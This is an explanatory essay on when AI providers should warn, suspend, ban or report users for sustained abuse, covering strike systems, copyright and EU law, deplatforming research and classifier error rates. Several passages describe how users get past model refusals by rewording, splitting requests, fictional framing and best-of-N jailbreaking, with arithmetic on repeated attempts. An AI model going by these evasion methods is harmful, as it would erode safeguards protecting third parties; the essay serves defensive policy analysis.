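# When an AI provider should stop serving a user after sustained abuse

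## What sustained abuse of an AI system is and what a provider can do about it

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and controls who may use it. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) are among the largest. Each publishes a usage policy that sets out what people may use its models for, and acts against some of the people who break it. Most breaches are small. Someone asks for something the policy forbids, the model refuses, and the person moves on.

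Sustained abuse is prohibited or cruel conduct that a user repeats over many messages or conversations, usually after refusals or warnings. The provider then has to decide whether to keep serving the user, what to do if it won't, and whether to tell anyone else.

### Three kinds of abuse

The most familiar kind of sustained abuse is repeatedly asking for prohibited help. For example, a user asks for working malware or a forged payslip, the model refuses, and the user rewords the request, splits it into parts or puts it in a story. The people at risk are third parties, such as the owner of the infected computer or the lender who trusts the payslip. Refusals protect them only as long as every attempt fails.

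A failure rate that looks low per message can be high for a user who keeps trying. If a model wrongly complies once in every 200 attempts, and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 200 times has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so the chance is higher for someone who learns from each refusal and lower for someone who pastes in the same sentence each time. Google includes attempts, not only successes, in the activity it treats as a sign of misuse. But a refusal alone proves little about the person who received it. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, that being blocked is not by itself a violation.

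Rehearsal of harm means using a model to plan, practise or dwell on a real act of violence or another crime. The user may never ask for anything that a model would ordinarily refuse. He might ask when a certain shop closes, or how to word a message to someone who has stopped answering, and each question is harmless alone. The target is at risk, and often the user is too, since an attack could end in the user's own death or imprisonment. The model may add very little information to the plan, but it lets the user go over it at any hour and get a reply each time.

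OpenAI has announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI now treats such fixation as a problem separate from requests for dangerous facts, so ChatGPT could end a chat even if the user hasn't asked for anything forbidden.

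The newest addition to the rules covers cruelty towards the model, in which a user insults, threatens or degrades it at length without pursuing any task. Anthropic began to prohibit this with the revision described in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). It is unclear whether this conduct harms anyone. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, points out that nobody can currently establish that Claude feels hurt. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* that Anthropic made the change while examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. If models have no such interests, the conduct has no direct victim, and the case for punishing it is much weaker than the case for acting against someone planning an assault.

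The kinds of abuse overlap. Some users berate a model after it refuses a request, hoping to pressure it into giving prohibited help. A provider that looked only at their tone would miss that purpose.

### The possible responses

A provider has more options than serving a user and banning one. From mildest to most severe, they are:

- Refusal: the model, or a filter around it, declines one request, and the user can carry on with the chat.
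- Conversation ending: the model or an automated system closes one chat to new messages while the account stays open.
- Warning: the provider tells the user that activity on the account may break the rules and that more of it could bring restrictions.
- Restricted features: the provider keeps the account open but slows it down or removes something, such as the ability to share chats.
- Pause: the provider suspends the account, and access returns after a set time.
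- Ban: the provider closes the account with no set end, often with a rule against opening another.
- Referral: the provider itself reports the user to the police or another authority.

Warnings, restrictions, pauses and bans are account actions, meaning they apply to the whole account. A refusal or a conversation ending affects only the current exchange, and the user can open a new chat right away. Referral to law enforcement is listed last because it is the most serious measure, but it does not have to come after the others. A provider can refer someone it has never warned, and it cannot undo the referral. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, but the company gave no baseline for comparison.

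OpenAI calls a pause a "temporary safety suspension" and a ban a permanent account closure. It may also close a banned user's other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. OpenAI typically responds to violations with a warning or a blocked reply and keeps bans for "egregious behavior", according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. When it chooses among measures, it weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

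The providers have given themselves wide permission to do all this. Anthropic tells users that it may "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" if it suspects a violation. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, that breaking its rules "may mean you lose access to our systems". Google may respond to repeated violations by restricting a person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. Restricting the Google account is a heavy penalty because many people keep their email in it.

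These clauses differ in how sure the provider has to be. Anthropic requires only suspicion, while Google describes what follows once it has confirmed a violation. A company that acts on suspicion can act sooner but will be wrong more often. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also gives it a broader right to suspend or discontinue a person's access "at any time without notice to you". The contracts therefore seldom prevent a provider from ending a user's access, but they give it almost no guidance on when to do so.

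### Who holds the account

An account action lands on whoever holds the account, and that is not always the person who typed the messages.

The simplest case is a consumer account, where one person signs up, accepts the terms and is responsible for everything done under the login. Anthropic forbids consumers to share accounts, so it can treat the account and the person as the same, though this will sometimes be wrong because a relative or flatmate has used the person's unlocked laptop.

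An organisation can hold the account instead of the individual user. If an employee signs up for Claude with a work email address, the account may be linked to the employer's, and the employer's administrator may be able to monitor and control it, including the employee's messages and the model's replies. The provider can then contact the employer as well as the employee about abuse. However, a ban could do more harm because the employee may need the tool for work, and the employer can learn things that the employee never meant it to know.

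The hardest case is a business that uses the API, the interface through which companies build a provider's model into their own products. OpenAI's *Business Terms* grant customers the right to do this, and Anthropic has separate terms for individual plans and for commercial customers. A person who chats with a shop's assistant or a writing app may be using Claude without an Anthropic account. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to that person, because Anthropic counts the end users of other companies' products as users. But the provider receives all requests under the business's key. Unless the business passes on some identifier, the provider cannot tell which customer is abusive, and revoking the key would cut off all of the business's customers.

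In practice, much of the work therefore falls to the business. OpenAI suggests that developers run content through its moderation tool to catch likely violations. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model for their own features.

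### How a chat differs from a post

Companies learned most of what they know about abusive users from social media, where the abuse consists of posts rather than chats with a model.

Other people cannot see a user's conversation with an AI system unless the user shares it. On a social network, the target of a threat or anyone else who sees it can report it. OpenAI also accepts reports about ChatGPT conversations, but from people with whom the chat was shared, and someone planning an attack has little reason to share theirs. Detection therefore falls almost entirely on the provider. OpenAI uses automated tools, including classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a given kind of violation), to flag conversations or accounts for review. Its staff may then review what was flagged, but if the software misses something, probably nobody else will catch it.

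The lack of an audience also changes what a sanction can achieve. A cruel post does damage when people read it, so a platform can limit the harm by taking the post down. Deleting a chat doesn't protect anyone in this way, because any harm comes later and elsewhere, through what the user does with the answer or with a plan discussed there. A ban ends the provider's part in that harm, but the user still has the plan and the provider can no longer see it.

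The provider's own model writes half of the text in a chat, so the provider can change the course of the exchange while it is going on by having the model refuse, ask a question or suggest a helpline. No social network has that power over a post. Anthropic separates a chat into inputs, which the user submits, and outputs, which the model generates, and it holds the user responsible for the inputs.

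When a model goes along with a user's violent plan, the provider becomes a participant. If this continues for twenty-nine nights and the provider bans the user on the thirtieth, a fair reviewer would want to know what the model wrote on the earlier nights. The transcript is also harder to interpret as evidence, because the model may have introduced a dark turn that the user then followed. A classifier that scores the whole conversation will score the model's text too, so a user could be flagged for sentences she did not write.

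### Four users

Four invented users show how much can hang on these differences. Each has an ordinary consumer account.

The novelist is writing a crime series and works on violent scenes every day. She asks the model for stabbings, a kidnapping, a torture scene told by the torturer, and sometimes a fact, such as how long a wounded character could stay conscious. Her victims and their town are fictional. Her conduct is none of the three kinds of abuse, but a crude classifier would flag her more often than almost anyone, which makes her an obvious candidate for a false positive, an innocent user whom the system marks as a violator. The written rules protect her only in part. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that Anthropic exempts "dark creative themes" from its rule on cruelty to models, so she can probably have Claude play the prisoner.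 But Anthropic also tells users not to "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence". That line has no exception for fiction, and an unsympathetic reviewer could cite it against her torture scene.

The second user is a man who returns every night to plans against his former partner, whom he calls by her first name. Over several weeks he asks about her shifts, where she parks, and what he will say when she sees him. On some nights he writes that he would never really do it. The model refuses a few of his messages, offers him a crisis line, and answers the rest, because most of them look ordinary on their own. This looks very much like rehearsal of harm, and if it is, a real woman is at risk.

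The third user torments the model for hours without giving it a task. He tells it that it is worthless, orders it to beg, praises it, and then starts again. When a chat closes, he opens another. He threatens no person and asks for no prohibited information, so the only reason to stop serving him is how he treats the model.

The fourth user repeatedly asks for sexual content about children, and the model refuses every time. He changes the wording, calls it a story, waits a day and tries again. He could say that he has only ever received refusals, but he cannot use the novelist's defence, because Anthropic prohibits the sexualisation of minors "including in fictional settings". OpenAI may warn people who seek child sexual abuse material, suspend them temporarily, and remove them permanently if they persist, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could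 End Accounts*. Anthropic commits to reporting such material to the authorities when it detects it, along with activity that facilitates its production or spread and situations in which a child may be at imminent risk. It is unclear from the wording whether repeated, refused requests for written stories fall under any of these categories.

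## How older platforms and the law treat repeat offenders

Social networks, internet access companies and lawmakers have dealt with repeat offenders for more than twenty years, so an AI provider can draw on their rules. But almost all of those rules concern material that someone published or copied. The four users just described only typed into private chats, where some of the rules work much less well.

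### Strike systems

A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty. YouTube usually gives a channel a warning for its first violation, and the warning expires after 90 days if the owner takes a short training course on the rule. A further violation can lead to a strike, which stops the owner from uploading or streaming for one week. A second strike within 90 days of the first stops uploads for two weeks, and after a third in the same 90 days YouTube may permanently remove the channel. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it, and deleting the offending video doesn't remove the strike sooner.

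Meta's penalty system for Facebook has more steps. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike usually brings only a warning, and strikes two to six temporarily block the user from particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from posting or commenting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later one for 30 days. If the user keeps breaking the rules, Meta disables the account. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*.

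Expiry periods matter as much as thresholds because they determine how close together violations must be before a company treats them as a pattern. Someone who breaks a rule every 100 days would never have more than one active strike on YouTube, since each strike expires before the next one arrives. On Facebook the same person would have up to four active strikes at a time, enough to lose some features but never enough for a general block on posting, and neither system would ever close the account.

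Both companies can also skip the lesser penalties. YouTube may remove a channel after a single case of severe abuse, and Meta may disable an account after one post of child sexual exploitation.

Meta often used to impose a 30-day block early on for ordinary violations. It changed this policy after criticism from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, and now typically waits until the seventh violation before it restricts an account more generally. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, gave several reasons for the change. Meta sometimes punished people by mistake, for example when someone joked to a friend "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking them out to dinner. Nearly 80 per cent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Long blocks also made persistent offenders harder to spot, because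 a blocked user produces no new violations to count, so some of them stayed on Facebook longer.

YouTube (2019) reported an even more encouraging result, with 94 per cent of those who received a first strike never getting a second.

These figures support warning people first, but less strongly than they seem to, because neither company compared the users it penalised with similar users it left alone. Some of the penalised users might have stopped anyway, and others may have offended again without getting caught or moved to a new account. Ignorance of the rules does seem to explain part of the pattern. In a survey described in Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, over 44 per cent of Instagram respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 36 per cent said Meta had misunderstood their post. People who have just broken a rule have an obvious reason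 to give either answer, but a warning is easy to send and would help anyone who was telling the truth.

Strikes are harder to count in chats than on platforms where each post can be counted separately. A user who rewords the same forbidden request forty times in one evening could be given one strike or forty. When Meta removes several posts at once without notifying the user of each removal, it may count them as a single strike. This is sensible because the user had no chance to correct course in between. An AI provider could likewise count everything before its first warning as one violation and start a new count afterwards. It could also treat each refusal as a notice, but that would be harsher, since models sometimes refuse harmless requests and users may reasonably rephrase them.

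Under a rule like this, the man who keeps asking for sexual content about children would collect strikes quickly. The man planning against his former partner might get no strikes, because the system counts individual breaches and most of his messages break no rule when read alone. The novelist could get more strikes than he does, since she sends so many violent scenes that even a small error rate in the classifier would give her several undeserved ones a year.

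The lack of an audience for most chats is less of an obstacle to strikes. YouTube applies its rules to private and unlisted videos too, so there is precedent for penalising material that almost nobody else can see. However, the owner of a private video can make it public at any moment, which gives YouTube a reason to police it that doesn't apply to most chats.

### Copyright and the duty to terminate

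Strike systems are voluntary, but US copyright law gives internet companies a legal reason to cut off repeat offenders. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects companies from liability for their users' infringements if they meet certain conditions. One condition, in section 512(i), is that the company has adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Lacking such a policy is not illegal, but a company without one loses the protection and has to defend itself on other grounds if a copyright owner sues.

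Congress didn't precisely define "repeat infringer" in the statute, as Sawicki pointed out in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, and litigants have had to ask the courts what it means.

The longest dispute over this issue involved Cox Communications, a US internet access provider. Sony and other record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of alleged copyright infringement in 2013 and 2014 (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Cox had a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended in termination. Over those two years, it terminated 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

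That contrast hurt Cox in the lower courts. In 2018, in a case brought by a different music company, a federal appeals court held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and so could not use the shield. A jury then found Cox liable to Sony and the other labels and awarded them $1 billion, slightly under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The jury relied on two theories:

- Vicarious liability: a company can be liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. The appeals court rejected this part of the verdict because subscribers paid Cox the same flat fee whether or not they infringed.
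- Contributory liability: a company can be liable for its own part in bringing the infringement about. The appeals court upheld this part because Cox knew of specific repeat infringers and kept serving them to avoid losing revenue.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment 9–0 on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Seven justices held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, and failing to terminate accounts that it knew people used to infringe was not enough.

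*Cox* implies that an AI provider in the United States is not contributorily liable merely for continuing to serve a known copyright infringer. But the Court left vicarious liability alone, as Ochoa notes. It also didn't mention its own 1982 trademark rule, under which a supplier is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. Nor does the case address violence. If a man used a model to plan an assault on his former partner and then carried it out, she would sue under other law, such as negligence, and the provider could not rely on *Cox* as a defense.

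The facts also differ, because Cox carried data and, unlike an AI provider, wrote none of it. Cox also couldn't tell who in a household had infringed, or whether a neighbour had the Wi-Fi password. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, relied heavily on Cox's inability to identify the infringer. They would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, and they accepted that a court can sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a consequence is substantially certain. A provider that holds a full transcript from a single-user account would find it harder than Cox to avoid liability under that test.

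Ochoa criticises the majority on similar grounds. The Court relied on an earlier case about video recorders, whose maker sold the machine and had no further dealings with the buyer. A company that provides a service, by contrast, has a continuing relationship with each user and may learn partway through what a particular user is doing. I think this criticism is right and applies more strongly to an AI provider, which has to generate a new reply every time the user returns.

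The majority counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it had discouraged infringement. An AI provider with a working system of graduated penalties could make the same argument, though Cox's 32 terminations suggest that relying on a rarely applied policy would be unwise.

### The European duty to suspend

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension must last for "a reasonable period of time".

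Several of these words narrow the duty. The content has to be illegal, so breaking a company's own policy isn't enough, and Article 23 doesn't cover the user who torments the model. It has to be manifestly illegal, which the Act's preamble explains as evident to a layperson without substantive analysis. The user must also provide it frequently. The preamble leaves platforms free to take stricter measures, particularly over serious crimes such as child sexual abuse material.

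Before suspending anyone, the platform has to assess the individual case, and the third paragraph of Article 23 lists the minimum it must consider:

- Number: how many items of manifestly illegal content the user provided within a given period.
- Proportion: what share they made up of everything the user provided in that period.
- Gravity: how serious the misuse was, including the nature of the illegal content and its consequences.
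- Intention: what the user meant to do, where the platform can identify it.

This is the most useful checklist that an AI provider could borrow, but the provider would need to apply proportion carefully. Proportion protects heavy users, because ten bad items mean less among 20,000 than among twenty. It would help protect the novelist from a classifier's occasional mistakes, but it could also hide the danger in the case of the man with the former partner. If he also uses the model at work all day, his questions about her might be one per cent of his messages, but they would be just as alarming. A provider should probably let gravity override proportion whenever a specific person is at risk.

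Intent is often easier to judge in a chat than in a post, since people tell a model why they want something. They also lie about their reasons, because a good explanation may get them past a refusal.

Article 23 applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. A private chat doesn't reach the public, so the article doesn't fit it well. However, AI services have begun to fall under other parts of the Act.

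On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. All three had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The ChatGPT decision was the first of its kind about an AI chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The three services have until January 2027 to meet extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risk that they spread illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI could decide to suspend more repeat offenders as part of that work, but the search-engine classification doesn't make ChatGPT subject to Article 23.

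Before the Commission's decision, the lawyers Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform. They considered it partly a platform mainly because of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose and can offer to others. The decision doesn't fully settle the point, because a service can be an online platform without being a very large one. If custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT a platform, Article 23 could cover someone who keeps publishing illegal ones, but it would still be a stretch to apply it to a person who only chats.

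Other providers also accept that the Act covers part of what they do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) puts "some aspects" of Claude.ai within the Act's scope without listing them. It does describe how Anthropic and an outside search provider block certain web addresses, so web search is probably one of them. In Inflection AI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the maker of the chatbot Pi reports its European user numbers under an article that applies to platforms and search engines. For now, then, a provider can use Article 23 as a model for handling abusive private chats, but it would be hard to show that the article binds it to do so. (The Act's separate rules on giving reasons and handling complaints matter more once a user wants to appeal.)

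### Suspensions with and without an end

A suspension under Article 23 has to end at some point. Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump had no end date, which became the main objection to it. On 6 January 2021, Trump published two posts praising the rioters while they were inside the US Capitol. Facebook removed the posts and blocked him for 24 hours, then extended the block indefinitely the next day.

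The Oversight Board ruled in May 2021, in *Former President Trump's Suspension*, that Facebook had been right to restrict Trump's account, given the continuing risk of violence. But it found that Facebook was wrong to suspend him indefinitely, because its published rules included no such penalty and it had set no criteria for lifting the suspension. Facebook's ordinary options were to remove content, suspend an account for a set time or disable it permanently. The Board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty and justify it. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, counted from 7 January 2021, and restored the account in early 2023.

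The Board's objection also applies to private users. Someone whose account is closed "until further notice" can't tell whether to wait, appeal or find another service, and the company never has to look at the case again. A fixed date lets the user choose among those options and makes the company return to the case.

It is less clear what the company should look at when the date arrives. Facebook could follow the news and judge whether the danger of unrest had passed. An AI provider that has paused service to the man planning against his former partner learns nothing new about him during the pause, so it knows no more on the thirtieth day than on the first. Bickert described the same problem with Facebook's long blocks, but it is worse for an AI provider, which has no public posts to consult.

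*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) was the Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent ban. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta permanently disabled his account, and the Board agreed. The account did not quite have enough strikes for automatic removal, so Meta acted under its separate rule for egregious violations, which the Board calls the "one and done" approach.

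Meta had already restricted this user ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction stopped him from streaming live but let him keep posting. The Board doubted that this penalty does much about violations in ordinary posts, and suggested suspending the ability to post instead. An AI provider could easily make the same mistake, for instance by removing the option to share chats from a user who never shares them.

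The Oversight Board also criticised the lack of a penalty between the two tracks. Once Meta judges a violation egregious, it can either disable the account permanently or apply the normal strike system. The Board wanted Meta to have the option of a long, fixed-term suspension when there are mitigating factors. It also criticised Meta's explanations, because one page listed a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another listed it at ten.

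The journalist in that case got Meta to review the threats only by complaining to employees she knew. The Board was right to find this alarming, since most targets know nobody at Meta. The target of a plan made in a private chat doesn't have even that option.

### What bans did to banned users and their audiences

None of these rules is evidence that bans work. Researchers have studied this on social media, and their results are often cited as support for banning people.

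Jhaver, Boylston, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, examined Twitter's bans of the provocative public figures Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. They used more than 49 million tweets to compare activity before and after each ban. Posts that mentioned the three men fell by about 92 per cent on average. The median supporter's number of tweets also dropped by about 13 per cent, and a score for toxic language in supporters' tweets dropped by about 6 per cent.

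The bans clearly reduced the attention these three men got on Twitter. But the researchers measured what other people wrote and did not check whether the men's own conduct improved. Other people don't post about a private chatbot user, so the main measure would be zero both before and after a ban.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver, Zannettou and colleagues, 2021) tracked two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, after Reddit acted against them and their members moved to their own websites. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among users from r/The_Donald.

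Much of the benefit here came from breaking up a group. Some members didn't follow it to the new sites, which outsiders were less likely to come across. A person who talks only to a model has no group to lose and wouldn't have recruited anyone. He can also switch to another company's model in a few minutes, since its usefulness to him doesn't depend on how many other people use it.

The closest comparison is a study of individuals banned from Twitter and Reddit. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed, Aldreabi and colleagues, 2021) matched suspended accounts with the same people's accounts on Gab, a network with looser rules. After their suspensions, these people were more active and more toxic on Gab, but their potential audience was smaller.

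On a social network, this may reduce the overall damage, since the person is somewhat angrier but few people can hear them. A conversation with an AI has no audience to lose, so only the increase in anger would carry over, which counts against a ban. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because the study could only include people who turned up on Gab. It missed anyone who gave up after being suspended, and the ban worked best for those people.

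None of the three studies measured whether banned users drop their plans, take them to a model with weaker refusals, or carry them out, which is what a provider needs to know. Providers could learn part of this by comparing users who fell just short of a ban with users who just qualified for one, and checking how many in each group came back under new accounts. They would still need help from rival companies, and perhaps from the police, to find out what happened to the rest.

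## Finding a pattern across many conversations

Providers find abusive users in private chats almost entirely through software, most of which scores one message or reply at a time. To judge an account, a provider has to combine many of these scores, which is easy to get wrong.

### From one message to a judgement about an account

OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar processes, which start with classifiers that score the user's messages and the model's replies. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models that have been specially trained or given special instructions, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once, each covering one type of harm. Together they have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so each check has to use little compute, which usually makes it less accurate than a more careful check. Both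 companies also use hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known abuse images.

Providers act on some scores immediately. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop the reply altogether. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs more checks. If they find nothing wrong, the user only has to wait a little longer. A provider can tolerate many errors at this stage because each one does so little harm to an innocent user. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. OpenAI attached the same caveat even to an older notice that told some users their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

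The provider then looks for patterns. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that a message can seem harmless alone but be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, where someone submits hundreds of slightly different versions of the same request until one succeeds. The man who keeps rewording his request for sexual content about children does this by hand. His pattern is fairly easy to find because his requests resemble each other and the model refuses them all.

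Rehearsal of harm is much harder to find by adding up scores. Neither company gives its formula in these documents, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose a classifier scores each message for violence from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.8. The man planning against his former partner sends ten messages a night for twenty nights, averaging 0.2. Over the same period, the novelist sends thirty messages a day, averaging 0.3. If no message scores above 0.8, counting flags finds neither of them. Adding up the scores gives him 40 and her 180, so whether the provider uses totals or averages, any threshold low enough to flag him would also flag her.

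Anthropic has a method that might do better, called hierarchical summarisation. The system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for concerns about the whole account. Anthropic describes using it to monitor harmful cyber activity and Claude's ability to operate a computer, and doesn't mention violence. But applied to the man, it would produce twenty summaries about the same woman's shifts and parking space, a pattern that no total of violence scores could show. The novelist's summaries would be about chapters and characters. However, the second step can't recover details left out of the first summaries. If they omitted that the victims were fictional, the novelist would look very dangerous.

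Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity. This should help with automated misuse and stolen logins, but much less with someone who writes about the same amount every night.

A provider can also use information from outside the company. OpenAI accepts reports of violations and may tell the people who file them whether it took action. Anthropic checks its own data against public research and monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. This monitoring may well find a criminal advertising malware, but it will rarely find evidence of a user rehearsing harm, because someone planning to attack a former partner has no reason to advertise it.

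In the last stage, human reviewers at OpenAI assess flagged activity together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, send the case for more detailed review, or conclude that the user has broken the rules or may commit an act of violence. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the level of risk.

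In OpenAI's child safety work, experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse, according to the company's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. They can therefore clear a user who was wrongly flagged, but they never see an abuser the classifier missed unless someone reports him.

### Why most flags for a rare danger are false

Even a very accurate classifier will flag more innocent people than guilty ones if the conduct it is meant to detect is rare enough. The following figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any provider with many users.

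Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are rehearsing a real attack. Its classifier flags 90 per cent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 people who are rehearsing an attack and about 100,000 who are not, so less than 1 per cent of flagged users are rehearsing one.

The same result is easier to follow as odds. Before any flag, the odds that a given user is a rehearser are about 1 to 100,000. A rehearser is 900 times as likely to get a flag as any other user (90 per cent against 0.1 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. The flag is strong evidence, but it only raises the odds to about 1 to 111.

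Now suppose human reviewers check every flag and keep 95 per cent of the true ones and 2 per cent of the false ones. This leaves 855 rehearsers and about 2,000 innocent users, so the chance that a user who is still flagged is a rehearser rises to about 30 per cent. The provider has also missed 145 rehearsers, 100 whom the classifier didn't flag and 45 whom the reviewers cleared. If it banned everyone still flagged, it would ban more than two innocent users for every rehearser.

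Reviewing all these flags would be affordable. At ten minutes each, it would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for nine or ten people. But account actions as a whole are far more numerous. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each ban for ten minutes would have required about 2,000 full-time staff. Many of those bans may have had nothing to do with what users typed, since Anthropic also bans accounts created from unsupported locations.

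A classifier's flags are right much more often when the abuse is more common. If 100,000 of the 100 million users repeatedly asked for malware, a classifier with the same error rates would flag 90,000 of them and about 100,000 innocent users, so nearly half of its flags would be right. A rule that works well for malware may therefore not work for rehearsal of harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't give error rates in their descriptions of these systems, so it is hard to know how close the example is to their actual rates. OpenAI concedes in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research because it is still calibrating them.

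### Why a second flag adds less than it seems to

The provider could avoid paying reviewers by acting only on users with two flags. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would flag 810 rehearsers twice (0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000) and about 100 innocent users (0.001 × 0.001 × 100 million). About 89 per cent of the users flagged twice would be rehearsers, compared with 30 per cent after human review.

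But the errors are not independent, because an innocent user who set off the classifier once will often keep doing whatever set it off. If something in the novelist's torture scenes resembles a real threat, the next chapter will probably contain it too. She triggers the same error every day, so her tenth flag adds almost no evidence beyond her first.

A small number of users whose ordinary use sets off flags can make the method unreliable. Suppose some of the 100,000 wrongly flagged users are like this and have a 90 per cent chance of another flag at the next check, while the rest were flagged by a fluke and have only the usual 0.1 per cent chance.

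| Share of wrongly flagged users who are like the novelist | Innocent users flagged twice | Chance that a user flagged twice is a rehearser |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 100 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | About 1,000 | 45% |
| Half | About 45,000 | 2% |

The rehearsers' flags would also be correlated, since someone whose wording triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again. But that could raise the number caught from 810 to at most 900, which hardly changes the table.

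A cybersecurity recruiter described what may be a real case of this on OpenAI's community forum, in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. The recruiter had been pasting in candidates' résumés for offensive-security jobs, which involve attacking a company's systems, with its permission, to find weaknesses. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse". Nobody has confirmed the recruiter's story, but the explanation is plausible because résumés for such jobs tend to list attack tools and techniques, so every new batch would look suspicious for the same innocent reason.

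Heavy users are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, someone who sends 50 messages a day has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one false flag in a year, compared with about 0.6 per cent for someone who sends 50 a month. This is another reason to let flags expire, as strikes do, and to weigh them against a person's total use.

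One bad rule can also affect many accounts at once. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, vrbarros, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, suspected that a harmless browser extension had caused a suspension. A reply on Google's forum announced that a "system-wide automated unban" was under way for affected accounts. When many users suddenly get the same flag, a provider should check the rule before suspecting the users.

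A second piece of evidence adds much more if it doesn't share the first one's sources of error. In the case of the man with the former partner, it could come from a separate system that checks whether the person he writes about seems to be real, or from a report by someone who knows him. Either would be stronger evidence than ten more flags from the first classifier.

Human review helps for the same reason, but repeated review creates its own risk. Suppose the novelist comes up for review every week, and reviewers wrongly uphold 2 per cent of false flags. If the reviews were independent, she would have about a 65 per cent chance of losing at least one review within a year. To avoid this, the provider could record why a reviewer cleared her and send her case back only if something new appears. But the same rule would also protect a dangerous user who had once passed as a novelist.

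### Thousands of people behind one account

All of this assumes that one account belongs to one person. When a business builds a product on a provider's API, thousands of people may send messages under the same key. Two flags on that account could come from the same person or from two strangers.

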